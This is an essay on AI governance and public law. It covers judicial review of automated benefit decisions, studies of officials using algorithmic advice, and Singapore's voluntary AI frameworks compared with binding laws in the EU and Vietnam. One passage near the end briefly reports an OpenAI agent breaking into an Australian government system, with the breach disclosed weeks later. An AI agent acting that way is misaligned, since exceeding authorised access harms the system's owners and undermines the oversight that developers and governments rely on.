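Sales is more hopeful about what existing law can do. In his SMU lecture, he relied on Allen's joint article to describe Singapore. He grouped it with the UK and Canada as countries that have chosen non-binding guidance over an AI statute. He argued that no single form of regulation is enough, and that judicial review will probably fill some of the gaps where legislation is missing. He thinks judgments also guide later conduct, because government lawyers use them to advise officials.

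One of his examples is *Johnson*, a case about Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The rules counted whatever wages a claimant received within each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend, an employer might pay early, so the claimant received two salaries in one period and the benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the rule because it kept the automated calculation simple for millions of claims. The Court of Appeal called the result "perverse" and held the scheme irrational.

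In *Johnson*, British officials went wrong by refusing to smooth income across periods at all, whereas the Australian error in Robodebt was to average it. No income formula is safe for every claimant, so an agency needs some way to notice the people it doesn't fit.

Three months later Sales gave British government lawyers a more cautious lecture, *AI and Public Law* (2025). Judicial review normally involves no oral evidence, little expert evidence and no routine disclosure of documents. A claimant who challenges an opaque algorithm may need the code itself, an expert to explain it and a chance to cross-examine the government's expert. Sales acknowledged that this would be slow and expensive. He added that English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons.

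Daly describes a harder problem in Canada, where software sorts some visa applications, automatically approves the simple ones on eligibility and sends the rest to officers. Over time, officers may come to suspect any application that reaches them and become stricter. A court reviews the information that was before the decision-maker, which would not reveal this drift. The claimants in *Johnson* could see the problem on their bank statements, and Bridges was a civil liberties campaigner who knew about the cameras. Someone on a secret list has neither advantage. *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), an essay on AUSPUBLAW, attributes much of the difficulty of bringing such claims in the UK to government secrecy. Courts can correct the cases that reach them, but that is a weak substitute for a duty to tell people that a program affected their case. Britain may yet introduce such a duty. A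 post for the Yale Journal on Regulation describes a dedicated British statute on AI in administration as now plausible.

### Officials who take advice from algorithms

If courts catch only some errors, more depends on the official using the machine. Allen reportedly claims that keeping people in that role can prevent later problems. *Pintarich* is an awkward example for this claim because Celantano, the human official using the tool, had the authority to decide and had spoken to the taxpayer, but never read the output.

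Experiments have had mixed results. In an early series, researchers asked people to judge a teacher's performance and gave them a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, but they were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern did not appear when the experiment was repeated with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggested that the scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

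The best evidence for Allen's position is a randomised trial in American child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some of the 4,681 families in the sample, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of being removed into foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change.

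The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, though Black children were only about 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate this comparison because letting the algorithm decide real cases was legally and practically impossible.

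Elsewhere, human oversight has worked less well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where an agency would need them most. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Overriding a tool does not always improve decisions. One study of sentencing found that race predicted when judges departed from the advice, though another found that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

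"Augment, don't replace" is therefore sound advice for some jobs but too general as a rule. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, understood what went into the score and discussed each case as a group. The caseworker in the benefit example has none of these advantages unless the agency lets her see the man's payslip or phone him to ask what he earned that month.

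## Whether Singapore's voluntary AI governance is enough

Most of what Singapore asks of companies that use AI is voluntary. In *Governing intelligence* (January 2025), Allen and colleagues say this approach suits the country for now, but they doubt it will always be enough.

### Advice from a government that can legislate

The authors call Singapore's approach **quasi-regulation**, meaning the government uses guidance, codes and standards to influence companies without binding them. They place it on a scale from industry self-regulation to direct regulation by law.

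The main example is the Model Framework, which IMDA launched at the World Economic Forum in January 2019 and revised a year later. It has two guiding principles: decisions made with AI should be transparent, explainable and fair, and AI should be "human-centric". Suppose a delivery company wants software to screen job applications from drivers. If it follows the second edition, it will do four things:

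- It makes particular managers responsible for the software and trains the staff who use it.
- It decides how closely people should supervise the software, depending on how likely and how serious a mistake would be.
- It checks the data and the algorithm for bias, which is a risk if most of the drivers it hired in the past were young men.
- It tells applicants about the software and gives them a way to raise concerns.

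Allen and colleagues point out that these ideas are much the same as those behind the EU's AI Act. But in Singapore the company can skip any of the four steps without breaking a rule.

AI Verify, a testing toolkit that IMDA and the data protection regulator launched in 2022, lets the company examine the software on its own systems. The company could compare how often the software rejects men and women with similar experience. The authors write that "one is tempted to say 'audit'", but an audit normally involves an outsider, and here the company tests its own software. The toolkit sets no ethical standard of its own. If the software rejected older women twice as often as young men, the test could reveal the gap, but the company would decide whether to act on it.

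As well as relying on goodwill, the authors stress that the general law still applies and that the government can add to it quickly. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), makes the first point about hiring, saying that an employer that uses AI must still comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. The rejected driver would still struggle to find out that she has a case, because all she gets is an email turning her down.

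The authors suggested that a law on a particular use of AI, such as spreading misinformation, might follow if the threat became serious enough. Parliament had passed one by the time the article appeared. Lim, who teaches law and computing at SMU, reports in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that Parliament took about five weeks in late 2024 to ban deepfakes of candidates in election advertising. He makes the best current case for the Singapore model, arguing that regulators enforce existing laws, Parliament fills urgent gaps, and testing lets companies prove that their systems are sound. Guidance can also become compulsory in practice if customers, insurers or government buyers insist on it.

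His evidence of enforcement is less convincing on AI itself. He cites penalties of S$1 million over stolen patient records in the SingHealth case and S$27.45 million against nine financial institutions over their controls on money laundering. These cases show that Singapore's regulators will punish companies, but not that they can spot a biased hiring tool. Lim also concedes that the system moves fastest on the harms that citizens see most easily, such as scams and deepfakes. Such a hiring tool is hard to see, and even a law passed quickly comes too late for the people whose treatment prompted it.

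Singapore's size gives Allen and colleagues another reason for caution about statutes. The country imports most of its technology, and a strict law of its own might clash with the rules of the United States, the EU or China. The summary of *Singapore's Evolving AI Governance Framework* (2025), the book chapter the article draws on, also highlights IMDA's double role as regulator and promoter. In the article, Allen and colleagues write that this role has "probably complemented" the collaborative style. That may be so, but they don't ask whether an agency with targets for AI adoption might be slow to recommend duties that would hinder adoption.

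### The authors' own doubts

Allen and colleagues worry most about accountability over the long term. They write that generative AI brings new risks to privacy and public information, and that a "more enforceable governance structure" could keep AI in line with ethical standards. They don't say what that structure would contain or when Singapore would need it. They also note that the Model Framework was supposed to apply to any technology, yet IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had to write a separate version for generative AI in 2024. That version raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would pay people harmed by AI without making them prove who was to blame. This would improve things for victims, but someone would have to make companies buy the insurance.

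Their doubts about user rights come from an earlier comparison that Luna worked on. In *Navigating Governance Paradigms*, Luna, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected 15 official documents on generative AI from the EU, the United States, China, Canada, the UK and Singapore. They sorted their contents into 15 processes, such as testing a model or handling feedback, and recorded which ones each region covered. Singapore fully covered five, partly covered five and missed five. It did well on testing and was the only region to deal fully with toxic output.

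The 2025 article lists one process, control over who can see and distribute generated content, as both partially covered and a significant gap. The chart in the original paper marks it as a gap. The other four gaps are data storage and sharing, model deployment, user feedback, and user rights and control.

Luna and colleagues put coverage at 92% for the EU, 75% for the United States, 31% for Canada and 21.8% for the UK, but they measured what governments had written down, in drafts and bills as well as laws. Part of the US score came from an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, three days after the article on Singapore appeared. Some of the coding is also debatable. The chart shows Singapore as not covering incident reporting, although that is one of the nine headings of its generative AI framework.

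Only the EU covered user rights, but the researchers left out documents that deal only with older kinds of AI, and they acknowledge that data protection laws may fill this gap. Singapore's data protection law fills part of it, because the driver can ask the delivery company for the personal data it holds on her and correct mistakes. But she has no general right to what matters most to her, an explanation of why the software rejected her.

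Finally, the authors question whether other countries could copy the model. The ASEAN guide on AI governance, which Southeast Asian governments adopted in early 2024, already resembles Singapore's framework. But Singapore is small and rich, its agencies are capable, and one party has long dominated its politics. Without those conditions, a government may be unable to back voluntary guidance with a credible threat of legislation. The authors also mention Singaporeans' trust in new technology, citing a survey of 210 people as part of their evidence. About 67% had used generative AI, and 69% of those users, or roughly 97 people, had liked it. Liking the technology doesn't show that they trust the government to control it.

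### Consent, data and copyright

Data protection law is a useful comparison because it is binding but leaves a lot to companies' judgment. Zhang, Shanmugam and Allen (2025), in *Comparing smart city data protection approaches* (also known as "Beyond Consent"), examine what happens when people can't realistically refuse to share their data. They argue that people have limited attention, see little point in reading notices and depend on the services around them. Smart cities make this worse because private companies often run essential infrastructure and gain little from asking for consent properly. For example, if a company puts cameras in a housing block's lifts, a resident on the fourteenth floor who doesn't want to be recorded has to take the stairs.

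Singapore amended its Personal Data Protection Act in 2021 to place more of the burden on organisations. The lift company, for instance, may now use some data without consent if it first assesses any harm to residents and has a legitimate interest that outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability model. They call Singapore's law as a whole a hybrid, because it still requires consent where consent makes sense and elsewhere requires the company to assess and justify what it does instead.

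Critics say that this favours business, and the lift example shows why, since the company weighs its own interests against the residents'. The article proposes giving the people whose data is at stake a say in making and applying data policies. This is a good idea if residents can change the outcome, for example by shortening how long the company keeps its footage, but a survey that the company may ignore would add little. Even then, the Act would not cover a housing agency that ran the same cameras itself, because it exempts public agencies.

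Later guidance has strengthened the consent side of the hybrid. According to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*, new guidelines in July 2026 encouraged companies that use personal data for generative AI to explain which data they use, how they use it and how customers can opt out. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents are straining notice and consent. A user who tells an agent to plan a holiday, for example, can't foresee every company that will receive her passport number.

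In copyright, Singapore legislated early and in AI developers' favour. Its 2021 Copyright Act lets them copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes training AI, and overrides contract terms that exclude this right. Allen and colleagues guess that the drafters had in mind systems that classify things, not ones that generate text and images, and might have written the exception differently had they foreseen the disputes. Allen had also helped to prepare *When Code Creates*, a report on AI and intellectual property by Ha, Teh and colleagues (2024) for his centre and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS). The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) appeared in January, and a government consultation followed from August to October. In *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property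 Regime* (2026), the Ministry of Law and IPOS state that the exception is meant to cover generative AI, though this does not settle whether Parliament would have chosen the same wording had it known about today's models. They also ask whether the law needs clearer wording on scope and on lawful access. For example, a developer who gets round a paywall loses the exception, but one who ignores a website's "robots.txt" file, which asks automated programs to keep out, does not.

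### The case for binding law

People who favour a statute tend to consider the rejected driver before the company. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Once the relevant duties apply, its maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. Regulators can fine companies that don't comply, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. Supporters see this as ordinary product safety combined with respect for basic rights. They argue that safety checks on lifts aren't voluntary, and that a careful company shouldn't lose business to one that saved money by skipping checks.

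Vietnam has brought this approach to Southeast Asia. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and combines duties with support for the domestic AI industry. Its backers reject the idea that a country must choose between regulating AI and developing it. Vietnam also imports much of its AI, so its law weakens the argument that a technology importer must rely on soft law, although Vietnam's market is far larger than Singapore's.

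Some Singaporean politicians also want binding duties. Patrick Tay, a member of parliament, asked for risk assessments, human oversight, a right to know and penalties in place of voluntary frameworks for AI at work. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) that it was monitoring the trend and that countries had taken different approaches.

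Allen and colleagues object that hard law on AI is probably "the most challenging form of regulation to get right". The EU's experience gives them some support. Its lawmakers had to fit general-purpose models into a scheme they had built around systems with specific purposes. In July 2026 they amended the Act to simplify its implementation, in a regulation covered by the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026). A roundtable that Allen's centre held with a regional think tank in March 2026 reached a similar view. The Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that AI statutes can show political commitment and help agencies work together, but may go too far or date quickly. It names participants from government, research bodies, a law firm, and companies and their trade associations, including OpenAI, Amazon and TikTok, but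 none from consumer groups or trade unions.

The objection is a good argument against a single law for all AI, but a weaker one against a narrow duty. Singapore could require employers to tell applicants when software has rejected them, without defining every kind of AI or predicting what models will do next. Soft law also goes out of date, and IMDA has had to add versions of its framework for generative AI and then for agents. IMDA can revise guidance more quickly than Parliament can amend a statute, but the delivery company is still free to ignore the revised guidance.

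### The forecast after nearly two years

In January 2025, Allen and colleagues wrote that Singapore's treatment of generative AI was unlikely to "depart radically" from its existing approach in the near future. They thought a scandal or shock could bring quick regulation of a particular sector, and they expected more technical standards.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, fits the forecast. It is voluntary, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, admitted that it was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). It advises companies to have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions and to tell users when they are dealing with an agent. In May the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked what would turn this advice into enforceable standards for high-risk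 sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that it would keep monitoring and adjusting the framework, but didn't say what would lead to enforceable standards. In July the ministry told another member that regulation would depend on how people use a system, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. These factors are sensible, but a company couldn't use them to predict when the law will change.

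The prediction about standards has also come true. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that in April two Singaporean agencies proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. The central bank, which has consulted on AI risk guidelines for finance, is also developing a system with banks and AI companies to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. That would help with the disputes over automated acts that courts now have to resolve afterwards.

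So the forecast has held, although its exception for shocks makes it hard to disprove. Only a general AI law with penalties would clearly have contradicted it, and Singapore had not passed one by early December 2026. The government's language has changed more than its rules. In 2023 officials said they were not planning a law specific to AI. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, which has hundreds of standards and regulations, and said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time.

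A shock of this kind may already have happened abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that a Singaporean member of parliament then asked whether developers must promptly notify the local authorities of such incidents. Senior minister of state Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, that its own organisations must protect themselves, and that the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting. Teo said the government was also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

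This incident exposes a weakness that Lim identified in August. Singapore's model works mainly through the local organisations that use AI systems, such as banks and clinics, and an attack from abroad may not involve any of them. A duty on large developers to report breaches promptly looks like the best candidate for Singapore's next binding rule, because it would be narrow and fairly easy to obey. It would be harder to enforce against a company with no business in Singapore.

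In November the government took a smaller step. Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. Senior minister of state Jasmin Lau supports the aim in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), but leaves open whether Singapore will need a national registry. The government's technology agency is already building an internal registry that links each public-sector agent to a responsible officer. Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

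### Evidence that voluntary rules work

Allen and colleagues write that only experience will show whether Singapore's approach is effective, but experience won't show much unless somebody collects the right data. The number of companies that use AI Verify would be a poor measure, because the companies that volunteer are probably the careful ones.

A better test would begin with a random sample of employers, including some that have never read the Model Framework. Researchers could send their hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age or sex, then repeat the exercise after some of the employers had adopted the framework. If the gap in rejections shrank at those companies but not at similar ones, the framework would probably deserve some credit. If companies with good results on their own tests did badly on this one, self-testing would not be enough. Researchers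 should also count how many applicants learned that software had rejected them, complained and got a fresh decision, because software that is fair on average can still make mistakes that nobody corrects.

The government has not described any check of this kind. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 how it would audit AI models against the Model Framework, MDDI (2026) pointed to its guidelines and testing tools and said standards were still developing. The six-city study that Allen has joined may help a little. It includes Singapore and Ho Chi Minh City, so its interviews and surveys could compare the experience of residents under Singapore's voluntary guidance with that of residents under Vietnam's new law. But it will follow public AI systems rather than private employers, and the two cities differ in many ways besides their AI rules.
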